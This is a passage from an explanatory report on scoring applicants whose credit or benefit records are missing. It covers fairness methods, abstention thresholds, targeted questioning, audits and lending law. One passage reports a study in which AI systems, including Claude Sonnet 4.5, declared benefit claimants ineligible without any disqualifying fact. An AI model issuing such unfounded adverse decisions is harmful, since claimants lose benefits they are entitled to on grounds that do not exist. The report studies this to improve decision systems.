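where a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Finding the best tree is slow, so they stop after 60 seconds and combine about 30 imperfect trees. On COMPAS, with artificial blanks, the trees were more accurate than the three existing fairness methods at the same gap in false negative rates. On Adult, the census data, they tied with one of those methods. They also tested a survey of American high school students in which parents of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students had left more questions blank. Their trees were more accurate when a larger gap was acceptable, but an existing method achieved the smallest gap.

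Feng and colleagues' proof that filling in blanks can make a fair model less accurate also supports keeping the information that a value is missing. They tested indicators, formulas whose other weights change when a value is missing, and a method that groups similar patterns of blanks and trains a fair model on each group. On COMPAS and a version of Adult, keeping the information made little difference when values were missing at random or completely at random, but it clearly helped when they were missing not at random. The researchers had created the blanks in those two datasets, but keeping the information also generally helped on the student survey, where the blanks were real.

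Feng and colleagues want to keep the information that protected user consent removes. Both positions make sense because they protect different people. Knowing who has a blank can help a fairness method even out error rates between groups, but it doesn't protect a reliable person within a group. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that using blanks can harm individuals, for example when someone's pattern of blanks puts them in a group with a less favourable model.

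Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026) tested simpler methods in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* and got a result that seems to contradict both papers. They compared deleting incomplete rows with filling blanks using the most common value, a regression estimate, or the values of similar people. They trained four types of model on COMPAS, Adult and a German credit dataset with 1,000 borrowers, with the rate of missing data set at 50 percent. They measured three gaps between groups for two protected traits in each dataset, making 18 comparisons.

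How blanks were handled made a statistically significant difference in 13 of the 18, and the type of model did in 16. Deleting rows with blanks gave the smallest gaps on average, while filling blanks with the most common value or with values from similar people gave the largest. The cause of the blanks rarely mattered. Deleting rows reduced accuracy in the German data but did not clearly reduce it in the other two datasets.

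Bhatti and colleagues tested every model on people with complete records, so we can learn little about the trader from their results. This design also explains much of their disagreement with Feng and colleagues, since information about blanks can't improve predictions for people whose records have no blanks. Bhatti and colleagues left out multiple imputation because there is no accepted way to combine fairness measures from several filled-in tables.

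### Avoiding inputs that are often blank

A newer idea is to train a model that seldom needs a missing value. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, add a penalty to the training goal:

error + α × share of people whose prediction needs a missing value

One example is a decision tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment. An ordinary tree, with an AUC of 0.74, starts with the result of a brain scan, which 77 percent of patients never had. The new tree starts with a short memory and reasoning test that patients have taken, and uses the scan only if the score is low. Its AUC is 0.73, and it never needs a missing value. Across the real datasets tested, accuracy was similar with and without the training penalty in nearly all cases.

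A lender's tree could likewise start with mobile money takings and turn to the bureau file only when the takings are irregular. This would help a trader who has phone records, provided the lender had enough repayment data to know how well takings predict default. It can't help someone for whom every useful input is blank. The penalty also depends on the share of applicants who lack an input, so it does little for small groups. If only 2 percent lack an input, relying on it for everyone adds just 0.02 × α to the model's training goal.

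A linear formula uses the same inputs for everyone. To train one, Stempfle and colleagues penalise an input's weight more heavily the more often the input is missing, which makes the model more likely to drop it. If a formula dropped bureau loans, the trader would no longer lose points for having none, but the clerk would also get no points for a repaid loan.

*MIRRAMS* (2025) addresses patterns of blanks that change after training, for instance when a phone company stops sharing data or a lender moves from the first city to the second. It hides extra values during training so that the model learns to handle patterns it hasn't seen. In a simple version, hiding the records of half the 4,000 borrowers at random would add 2,000 blanks with a default rate of 6 percent to the 1,000 real ones. The default rate among all the blanks would fall from 10.8 to 7.6 percent, which would shrink the trader's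 penalty as a side effect. The method is designed to keep accuracy stable, however, and it can perform badly if the artificial blanks don't resemble those in later data.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it assumes | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing indicator without a limit | Blanks keep the meaning they had in past data | Average accuracy for people with the same blank | Reliable people share the risk of everyone else with that blank |
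| Separate model for each pattern | Many past borrowers in each pattern | Accuracy for people with some records | Unstable scores for rare patterns, and no relief for people with no records |
| Protected user consent | Few optional inputs, and base features that don't reveal who has a blank | People with a blank from any inference based on it | Too few predicted defaults, which the lender or other borrowers pay for |
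| Multiple imputation | Values are missing at random | People with a blank, as long as nobody adds an indicator | Wrong estimates if the assumption fails, and more computing |
| Limit on the missing indicator | A sensible reference value for a blank | People with a blank from scoring below that value | Higher predicted risk for people with records |
| Deleting incomplete rows | Future applicants have complete records | Nobody who applies with a blank | Lost data, and no score for people with blanks |
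| Fairness-aware trees | Known group membership during training | Groups from unequal error rates | Slow training, and no protection for individuals within a group |
| Avoiding missing values | Other inputs can do the same job | People who lack commonly missing inputs | A little accuracy, and little help for small groups |
| Hiding extra values in training | Artificial blanks resemble future ones | Accuracy when the pattern of blanks changes | A smaller penalty at best, with no guarantee |

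## Decision rules and tests for people the data do not cover

Training methods change how a model handles missing data, but the lender still has to choose which outcome the model predicts and decide what happens to applicants whose files contain too little data to support a prediction.

### Choosing the target

A lender whose customers all have bank loans may not notice that "has a documented history of repaying" and "will repay" are different targets. Suppose 1,000 clerks and 1,000 market traders borrowed last year, and 94 percent of each group repaid. The clerks borrowed mostly from banks, so the credit bureau has records of 90 percent of their repayments. The traders borrowed mostly from wholesalers and savings clubs, so the bureau has records of only 20 percent of theirs.

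| | Clerks | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 940 | 940 |
| Repaid, with a bureau record | 846 | 188 |
| Prediction of a perfect model of "will repay" | 94% | 94% |
| Prediction of a perfect model of "documented history of repaying" | 84.6% | 18.8% |

The model that predicts documented repayment gives a trader less than a quarter of a clerk's score, although both groups repaid equally well. An accuracy check wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model predicts its target accurately. Filling in blanks or limiting a missing-value indicator wouldn't help either, because the missing records are in the outcome column.

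Researchers call this kind of systematic mismatch label bias. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives a medical example. Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than white patients with the same health-related attributes, so doctors diagnose less of their diabetes. A model that predicts diagnoses accurately will therefore underestimate their risk of having diabetes.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) warns that collecting more data under a biased target can make matters worse. Files on another 10,000 traders would only make the lender more confident in the 18.8 percent. Removing an input sometimes helps, and *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which doing so always improves predictions of the true outcome. If the lender dropped occupation, both groups would get 51.7 percent, which is far too low but ranks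 them equally.

A safer target is whether borrowers repaid this lender's loans, because the lender records every payment whatever the borrower's job. Its records still leave out everyone it refused. Kanziga and colleagues used bank-account ownership as their target, which is a less direct measure of repayment. They say their results describe the "eligibility gate" people face before anyone lends to them, and that default is a separate question.

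### Writing down what each blank means

Before the system goes into use, the lender can give each blank one of three codes and state what the system may infer from it.

| Code | When it applies | What the system may infer |
|---|---|---|
| True zero | A source that covers the whole question has no entry for this person | The event did not happen |
| Unknown | The source covers only part of the question, or the match may have failed | Nothing about this person's conduct, though an average for similar people may still inform the estimate |
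| Withheld | The person has the record and declined to share it | Only what the lender has announced in advance, which may be nothing |

"Withheld" requires some evidence that the record exists, as with a salaried clerk's payslips. Without such evidence, the blank should stay "unknown".

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested a similar scheme on medical risk scores. A language model read emergency notes and marked each finding as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary code then calculated the score. On 1,200 synthetic cases, with a simulated doctor answering questions about the unknowns, the system chose the right risk category 99.4 percent of the time. When it treated unmentioned findings as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2 percent, and it put 8.5 percent of patients in too low a category. Of 584 real case reports, only 52 percent contained enough information to determine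 the category.

### Accept, refuse, or not enough evidence

A single cut-off forces every applicant into acceptance or refusal. Since about 1970, researchers have studied classifiers that can also abstain, leaving a case undecided. In Yao's three-way decision model, the limits of the undecided band follow from the losses assigned to each action. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies this model to robots.

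The lender in the earlier examples loses $100 on a default and $12 in interest when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Suppose that it can also make an enquiry for $2, and that a share e of enquiries reach the wrong answer. For an applicant with default risk d, the expected losses are

accept: 100 × d

refuse: 12 × (1 − d)

enquire: 2 + e × (100 × d + 12 × (1 − d))

The lender should choose whichever is smallest.

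| Enquiries that reach the wrong answer | Accept if risk is below | Refuse if risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 83.3% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 42.3% |
| 25% | 6.4% | 20.6% |
| 40% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

With a single cut-off at 10.7 percent, the lender refuses all 1,000 applicants without files in the first city because their average risk is 10.8 percent. With the third option, it would enquire about them in every row of the table. The band nearly vanishes when enquiries are unreliable, so *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes the reviewer's error rate in its break-even thresholds. An invented bank in the *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) has a very wide band. It refuses people whose chance of being creditworthy is 28.6 percent or less, approves those at 94.7 percent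 or above, and asks for documents or a manual review in between.

The $12 covers only the lender's loss. If a wrong refusal also costs the trader $30 in lost sales, and the lender counts that, the refusal point in the 10 percent row rises from 42.3 to 74.9 percent. Someone has to choose these figures. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test problems that omit the cost of one kind of error, for which the correct response is that no threshold exists. A lender that can't agree on costs could instead cap its error rate or fix the share of cases it decides. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that the best rule then has the same form as the one based on costs: it decides the cases with the lowest expected error and leaves the rest.

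An estimate can fall inside the band even when no evidence is missing. A clerk with ten years of mixed records could have the same 10.8 percent risk as the trader, but there may be nothing left to ask about the clerk. An enquiry about the trader could move the estimate towards 6 percent or towards 30. The lender should therefore reserve "not enough evidence" for people about whom it can still learn something that would change the decision.

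Language models have been poor at recognising when a case lacks the facts needed to decide it. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado and left critical facts out of 56 percent of them. Four AI systems recognised the gap only 15 percent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact.

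Detailed instructions, including one to withhold a decision when facts were missing, raised GPT 5.2's accuracy on incomplete cases from 30 to 90 percent. They also lowered its accuracy on complete cases from 85 to 68 percent. Afane and colleagues reached 89 percent accuracy on both kinds of cases with a procedure that lists the legal requirements, checks each against the stated facts, and then reviews the result. The models are about a year old, and real files are messier than test questions with facts neatly removed.

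### Asking for the item that could change the decision

Active feature acquisition means choosing which further input to obtain for each person. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with a lower and an upper probability threshold. The system keeps requesting the item expected to change the estimate most, and stops when the estimate crosses a threshold or further items no longer help.

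Vera Zúñiga's method suits a points scorecard better. The lender calculates the range of scores still possible and asks a question only if the answer could change the decision. On the first invented scorecard, the trader starts with 420 points and needs 500. If the lender has established that the trader has no defaults, repaid loans could add up to 120 points and a steady income 50, so the score could be anything from 420 to 590.

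Proof of income could raise the score only to 470, so the lender would also have to ask about loans. Proof of loans could settle the decision on its own, so the system puts that request first.

| What the trader can show | Possible scores | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No loans in the past year | 420 to 470 | Refuse, with no question about income |
| One repaid loan and no others | 460 to 510 | Ask about income |
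| At least two repaid loans | 500 to 590 | Accept |
| Loans, but no proof of repayment | 420 to 590 | Ask about income, then use a fallback rule if the answer is still open |

The trader brings the wholesaler's receipts and the savings club's ledger, which prove that the trader repaid two loans. The lender accepts without asking about income or phoning the trader's sister about the third loan.

In Vera Zúñiga's tests, this method was as accurate as asking about every unknown, but it needed 0.92 questions per case instead of 1.78. Claude Opus 5.5 was about as accurate when it ran the whole conversation itself, but 9.5 percent of its questions could not have changed the result.

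A model that predicts probabilities rarely rules anything out, so the lender has to compare the expected gain from asking a question with the cost of asking it. In the first city, asking for a year of phone records would identify 420 people worth lending to, for an expected profit of $1,680. It is therefore worth asking all 1,000 applicants if asking costs less than $1.68 per person.

A lender with a limited budget must also choose which applicants to check. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lender with $2,000 to spend on $400 loans. Five applicants have rich credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750 to society. Eight others have no history. Loans to four of them are worth $1,000 each and loans to the other four are worth nothing, and a $50 check on each applicant shows which loans are worth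 making. Lending to the five with histories produces $3,750. Checking all eight without histories and lending to the four good ones costs the same $2,000 and produces $4,000. By the same arithmetic, checks would not be worthwhile if they cost more than about $67 each.

These methods need training data that the lender may not have. Noriega-Campero and colleagues acknowledge that theirs requires complete records for everyone in the training set. Discarding incomplete records is a poor solution, because *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of training cases needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A lender that has never collected wholesalers' receipts can't know how well they predict repayment. Cai and colleagues suggest checking a small random sample first, though the lender would also have to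 lend to some of those people to see who repays.

### Hiding records on purpose

A lender can estimate the missing-record penalty by removing records from people who have them:

1. Select past borrowers with full files who repaid.
2. Score them with the system in use.
3. Delete the records that cash workers usually lack, such as payroll entries and bureau loans, and score them again.
4. Report the average drop and the share who go from acceptance to refusal.

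The clerk's score on the first scorecard would fall from 510 to 420, and the clerk would be refused. Deleting records at random would make the test too easy to pass, because cash workers tend to lack several related records at once.

*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that this test would suit. The system asks a language model how risky an applicant's occupation is and how risky the applicant is, then multiplies the answers. If an application states no occupation and the model cautiously rates the occupation as risky, the final risk score would rise. Deleting the occupation from applications that include it would show whether the score rises, and by how much.

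The test needs a baseline if the system's output varies from run to run. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar hid race and sex labels from an audit that recommends a fairness method. The recommendation changed in 37.3 percent of comparisons, but it changed in 53.8 percent when Tomar reran the audit with complete labels, partly because each rerun sampled different people. A lender that scores people with a language model should therefore also score the unaltered files twice.

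A clerk with deleted records still has a clerk's address and occupation, so the test may understate the trader's penalty. The test also can't show whether real applicants who lack those records are riskier on average.

### Error rates by thickness of record

An overall error rate can hide a large problem in a small group. If a lender wrongly refuses 8 percent of reliable people with thick files and 40 percent of those with thin ones, and thin files make up 5 percent of the total, the overall rate is 9.6 percent. To find the difference, the lender can:

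1. Group applicants by the number of accounts or months on file, with a separate group for empty files.
2. For each group, report the share of reliable people refused and the share of defaulters accepted.
3. Report how many people in each group received no decision, and how long they waited.

Undecided cases need their own column because they can distort accuracy. When Vera Zúñiga's simulated doctor sometimes couldn't answer or answered wrongly, treating missing findings as normal placed 8.4 percent of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3 percent when the method asked about them. Treating them as normal still had slightly higher accuracy, at 88 percent against 87, but that measure counted undecided cases as errors.

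The lender can't observe how refused applicants would have repaid, so it needs some exploratory loans, or comparisons between strict and lenient officers, to complete the second step. Rates for small groups are also unreliable, so the report should include the number of people in each group.

### Counting the people who are not in the data

Neither of those tests covers people who never appear in the lender's data. To count them, the lender needs a census or a household survey:

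1. Define the population the system is meant to serve, such as all working adults in a city.
2. Use the survey to estimate how many people there are in each occupation, sex and district.
3. Count the distinct people in the dataset in the same categories, after removing duplicates.
4. Divide the dataset's count by the survey's.

Suppose a survey finds 80,000 cash workers and 120,000 other workers, and the dataset contains 4,000 of the cash workers and 46,000 of the others. It covers 5 percent of cash workers and 38 percent of everyone else. If the model is right about 95 percent of the 50,000 people in the dataset, its accuracy across all 200,000 could be anywhere from 24 to 99 percent. The dataset can't narrow that range because it has no records for the other 150,000 people.

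People may also apply and still be missing from every accuracy check. *Hidden Tails* identifies 23,097 LendingClub applications from 2012 with no standard credit score. None led to a loan, so the record is consistent with any default rate from 0 to 100 percent. People who didn't apply because they expected a refusal are even harder to find.

In the East African surveys that Kanziga and colleagues used, 14 percent of people had a bank account. A dataset of bank customers could therefore have no blanks and still omit six in seven adults. Surveys also have gaps, especially among migrants and people without a fixed address. The CFPB's corrected count of credit-invisible Americans shows that subtracting the number of people with records from the population can give a badly wrong estimate of how many are missing. A coverage figure shows only who is missing, so the lender would still have to find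 out how those people repay.

### Delay and extra questions

A finding of "not enough evidence" can become a refusal that nobody has to justify. If a trader needs stock for a holiday market, an approval the following month comes too late. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that under-represented groups are more likely to receive uncertain predictions, and so face longer waits and more variable decisions by individual loan officers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that letting a model abstain when it is uncertain can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Neither paper measured how many people give up while waiting.

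A deadline would help, but the lender also needs a rule for cases still open when it passes. Vera Zúñiga's fallback is to assume the highest risk still possible. That leads to extra care in an emergency department but to refusal at a bank. A lender could offer a small first loan instead, and a welfare agency could pay provisionally while it checks.

Extra questions also burden applicants, often those with little time. The clerk can forward a payslip in a minute, while the trader may have to close the stall to collect receipts. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that active acquisition increases data collection about groups already under surveillance, and that one such method assumes an item is equally hard for everyone to provide. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) had already answered a similar objection by suggesting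 that a system could ask everyone for the extra information. That would apply the same rule to everyone, but the trader's receipts would be just as hard to collect. Considering applicants' time when deciding whether to ask a question would address the objection more directly.

Badly designed systems add to the burden by asking useless questions. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that questioned simulated households about 82 New York benefits. Llama 3.1 70B asked an average of 82 questions per household, often continuing until it reached the limit, while a smaller version stopped after six and made poor decisions. Decisions improved when each benefit's rules were turned into a short program that requested only the facts it needed. These models are old, and Claude Opus 5.5's results suggest that newer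 ones ask far fewer useless questions.

### Reviewers and concealment

Sending uncertain cases to a person helps only if that person has information the model doesn't. A loan officer who believes that an empty file means bad character will repeat the model's refusal. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova and others in which most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. A minority of decision-makers outperformed the algorithm, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them in advance. The research appears to concern bail judges, so it is indirect evidence about lenders. A lender could give reviewers new evidence, such as the wholesaler's receipts, and withhold the model's score until they have made their own assessment.

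Treating missing records leniently gives people a reason to hide bad ones, as protected user consent does. The risk is smaller for bureau data, because banks report defaults whether or not the borrower agrees. It is greater for records that applicants control, such as phone messages, because someone with a bad history can claim to have no account. Checking a sample of cases can catch some of this, as it can with signed statements.

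There is little evidence on how much people would conceal. In their test of strategic withholding, Leemann and colleagues assumed that people would hide an input whenever sharing it would hurt them. Vera Zúñiga's simulated doctor made mistakes at random, and Toles and colleagues' simulated households had no reason to lie, so neither study tested a questioning system on people who would gain from a false answer.

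## What the law says about scoring people without records

American and European law mostly let lenders count a missing record against an applicant, but both give some applicants a way to find out what is missing and supply it. How much this helps depends on why the record is missing.

### May a lender count an empty file against someone?

In the United States, a lender may usually deduct points from an applicant's score for having no credit file. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because someone receives public assistance or has used their rights under consumer credit law. The CFPB applies the act through Regulation B, which covers business loans as well as personal ones. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may consider any information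 it obtains, provided it doesn't use it to discriminate on one of those grounds. Having no credit file isn't one of them, so a lender may also design a loan especially for people without credit files.

The regulation does bar lenders from considering one kind of missing record. A lender may not consider whether a phone is listed in the applicant's name, but it may consider whether there is a phone in the applicant's home. This is probably because many married women shared a phone listed under their husband's name. The market trader would benefit from a similar distinction between having repaid a loan and having a bureau record of it.

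When lenders evaluate income from part-time work, alimony, pensions or public assistance, some rules also require them to look at the applicant's actual circumstances instead of statistics about a group. These rules could help a cleaner who works a few hours a week for cash and can show what she earns, but they don't cover a trader who works full time.

The provision most useful to the trader requires a lender, if an applicant asks, to consider credit information that never reached a bureau, as long as the lender would have counted the same kind of information from a bureau. By showing the wholesaler's receipts and the savings club's ledger, the trader could gain 80 points on the first invented scorecard and pass with exactly 500.

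However, a lender may restrict the types of credit it counts if it applies the restriction regardless of sex, race or another protected trait. A lender that counts only bank loans could ignore both documents. The trader also has to know to ask, and the CFPB's sample refusal letters don't mention this right.

Lenders that consider credit history must also count accounts that spouses share. If an applicant asks, lenders must consider an account in her husband's or former husband's name, provided she can show that it reflects her own creditworthiness.

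In January 2025 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, advised lenders not to reject first-time borrowers merely because they had no credit history. A junior finance minister repeated the point to parliament that August. The central bank presented its advice as good practice, so it doesn't give anyone a right to a loan. Lenders still set their own credit policies, and one could refuse the trader because it can't verify the trader's income.

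### When the penalty falls mainly on one group

A rule about missing records can harm one protected group more than others. Blattner and Nelson found, for instance, that minority consumers more often have thin files. For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognised the effects test as a way to challenge such patterns. Lawyers also call this disparate impact, or indirect discrimination.

Suppose an American lender refuses everyone without a file, and its applicants resemble those in the first city. A challenge might go like this:

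1. The applicants show that the policy excludes 16 percent of minority applicants and 8 percent of others.
2. The lender replies that it has a business need, because people without files default more often.
3. The applicants answer that the lender could meet the same need with less harm. It could ask for phone records, which would identify many profitable borrowers among people without files.

The lender's intentions don't matter in this argument. The test would not help cash workers as such, because they are not a protected group.

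The CFPB proposed removing the effects test in November 2025. The proposal drew more than 60,000 comments, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The CFPB published a substantially unchanged final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion violates the regulation only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy for a protected trait, intending to help or hurt people with that trait. A lender whose software accidentally turns blanks into zeros does not have that intention.

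The CFPB argues that the regulation must follow the act's wording. NCLC replies that the act's phrase "on the basis of" matches language the Supreme Court considered in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case from which the effects test comes, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind. NCLC represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits against the rule, so it has a stake in the outcome. But a court can reject the CFPB's reading of the act, and the agency held the opposite view under three earlier administrations.

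There are at least two such lawsuits. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that two nonprofit groups and two consultancies sued in Washington on 27 May. They argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures, and that its acting director's appointment was invalid. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit on 29 October.

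The first suit did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Lenders have some protection if the rule is later overturned. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* notes that ECOA shields them from civil liability when they follow an official interpretation in good faith. People refused credit in the meantime may therefore find it hard to win compensation under ECOA.

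Other laws still allow challenges based on effects. The Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so they remain available for mortgages and other home loans. The federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, but a repeal would not overturn the court's decision. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, applicants may have to rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes.

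These state protections are also under dispute. Mortgage lenders have challenged New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, which took effect in late 2025 (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

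### Does the lender have to explain a refusal?

American lenders must give the specific principal reasons for refusing consumer credit, or tell applicants that they can request those reasons. The 2026 rule left this duty in place. The sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include several reasons that can indicate a missing record.

| Reason on a sample form | What may have happened |
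|---|---|
| No credit file | The person never borrowed, used lenders that don't report, or has a file the bureau failed to match |
| Limited credit experience | The bureau has only a short history or a few accounts |
| Unable to verify income | The person earns cash, or an employer didn't answer |
| Unable to verify credit references | The person's lender has closed or keeps no records |

The reason a lender gives has to match the factor it used. A lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". From that wording, the trader would learn that this lender doesn't consider the wholesaler's receipts.

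The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. The commentary suggests that the lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose that, on the first scorecard, half of those people had two repaid loans and no steady income, and half had one repaid loan and a steady income. They would average 60 points for loans and 25 for income. The trader has no points for either, so the letter would list loan history first and income second. Someone who had never borrowed and had no income could receive the same letter.

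A lender that has enough data to decide may not give "incomplete application" as its reason for refusing. If it lacks data that the applicant can supply, it may refuse on that ground or send a letter stating what it needs and by when. It has to make a reasonable effort to collect the information. These rules resemble the "not enough evidence" outcome, which also has a deadline, but each lender decides how much information it requires.

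The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate notice when a refusal depends on a credit report. According to *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), this duty applies even if the bureau had no file on the applicant or a file with too few accounts. The notice includes the bureau's name and instructions for getting a free report and disputing anything inaccurate or incomplete.

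A dispute can help someone like applicant C, whose repaid loan is filed under an old phone number, but it does little for applicant B, who repaid a sister in cash. Regulation B does not require even ordinary lenders to report their accounts to a bureau, so a dispute may not add a loan that the lender never reported.

When a borrower has no credit score, the CFPB's *§ 1022.74 Exceptions* lets a lender that normally discloses scores send a notice that none was available, instead of one warning about less favourable terms. The lender must say in the notice that lacking a score can affect the cost of credit, but need not say whether this borrower is paying more as a result.

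### Can the applicant contest the decision?

European data-protection law gives people more ways to challenge an automated decision. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may make a significant decision about someone by computer alone only in limited circumstances. When it relies on a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. People also have a right to have incomplete personal data completed, including by adding a statement.

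In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just because the lender makes the final choice. If the agency returns no score and the lender's software automatically refuses the applicant, the lender's refusal would probably count as the automated decision.

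The court's February 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles used on her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. The trader, for example, could learn that two recorded repayments would have changed the decision. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

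The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which national laws were due to apply from 20 November 2026, extends some of these rights. An applicant can request human intervention whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The intervention includes an explanation, a chance to respond and a review. None of these rights guarantees a loan, and a reviewer who sees only the same empty file may reach the same decision.

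The directive also limits how lenders can fill gaps in a person's records. They have to use relevant and accurate information about income, spending and other financial circumstances. They may not use data from social networks or sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A bank statement can reveal a person's health or religion, so lenders that analyse transactions have to be careful about which details reach the model.

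### Does the data have to represent everyone?

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, along with systems that decide access to public benefits or screen job applicants. Developers must train and test these systems on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for their purpose. They must also look for gaps in the data and consider how to address them. Counting the people missing from a dataset, as described earlier, would be one way to find such gaps.

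The act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so whether they bind a developer now depends on that amendment.

A developer could meet the requirement for representative training data and still give every trader the group's average, because that data would not add records to any one trader's empty file.

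American credit rules have a narrower requirement. A scoring system may use age only if the system is statistically sound, and the lender must keep checking it on the lender's own data. The official commentary suggests comparing recent applicants with the people on whom the lender first validated the system. This comparison could alert a lender that had moved from the first city to the second. The commentary also suggests checking how often borrowers in each score range fall behind on payments, but that check covers only people who received loans.

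### Hiring software in court

Two American lawsuits test how far existing law applies to hiring software. In one, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the argument that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

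The case does not directly concern missing records, but a filter for employment gaps would matter if it excluded older applicants more often than younger ones. The software's treatment of the cook's unrecorded business could then be part of the evidence. The age claim would not help a younger cook with the same gap. The CFPB's rule doesn't affect the case because it changed credit regulation, and the effects test in employment comes from separate statutes and case law.

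In a more relevant suit, two job seekers alleged in January 2026 that the scores and applicant profiles produced by Eightfold, another hiring software company, are consumer reports under the FCRA, the law that covers credit bureaus. According to the FTC staff report, an employer that uses a consumer report must give the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights before rejecting them, and a notice afterwards.

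If the plaintiffs are right, the cook could see a profile that shows 30 months without work and dispute it as incomplete. But the FCRA doesn't require the employer to give its reasons. It also doesn't require the notice if the employer relies only on what the cook wrote in the application, so a gap calculated from the cook's own résumé might fall outside the law.

### Which blanks the rules reach

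The effects test protects people as members of a protected group, and the AI Act's data rules cover the data used to build and test the system, so neither depends on why an individual's record is missing. The other credit rules treat the four applicants described at the start differently from one another.

| Rule | A: never borrowed | B: repaid a sister in cash | C: loan filed under an old number | D: withheld phone messages |
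|---|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to consider unreported credit | Nothing to show | Only with proof, and if the lender counts family loans | Yes, with proof of a type the lender counts | Only if D shares proof |
| US right to dispute a bureau file | No | Unlikely to help | Yes | No help with the withheld messages |
| India's advice on first-time borrowers | Yes | Probably, if B has never had a formal loan | Unclear, because C has borrowed before | Unclear, because D has borrowed before |
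| EU rights to complete data and contest automated decisions | Can contest, but has no repayment to add | Can add a statement, which the lender may doubt | Can have the record corrected | Can contest, but the lender may still lack evidence |

Applicant C has the clearest remedy, because a record exists and someone only has to connect it to the right person. Applicant B can ask a lender to consider the sister's loan, but none of these rules requires the lender to accept it without proof. Applicant D can usually fill the gap only by giving up the privacy that the refusal was meant to protect.
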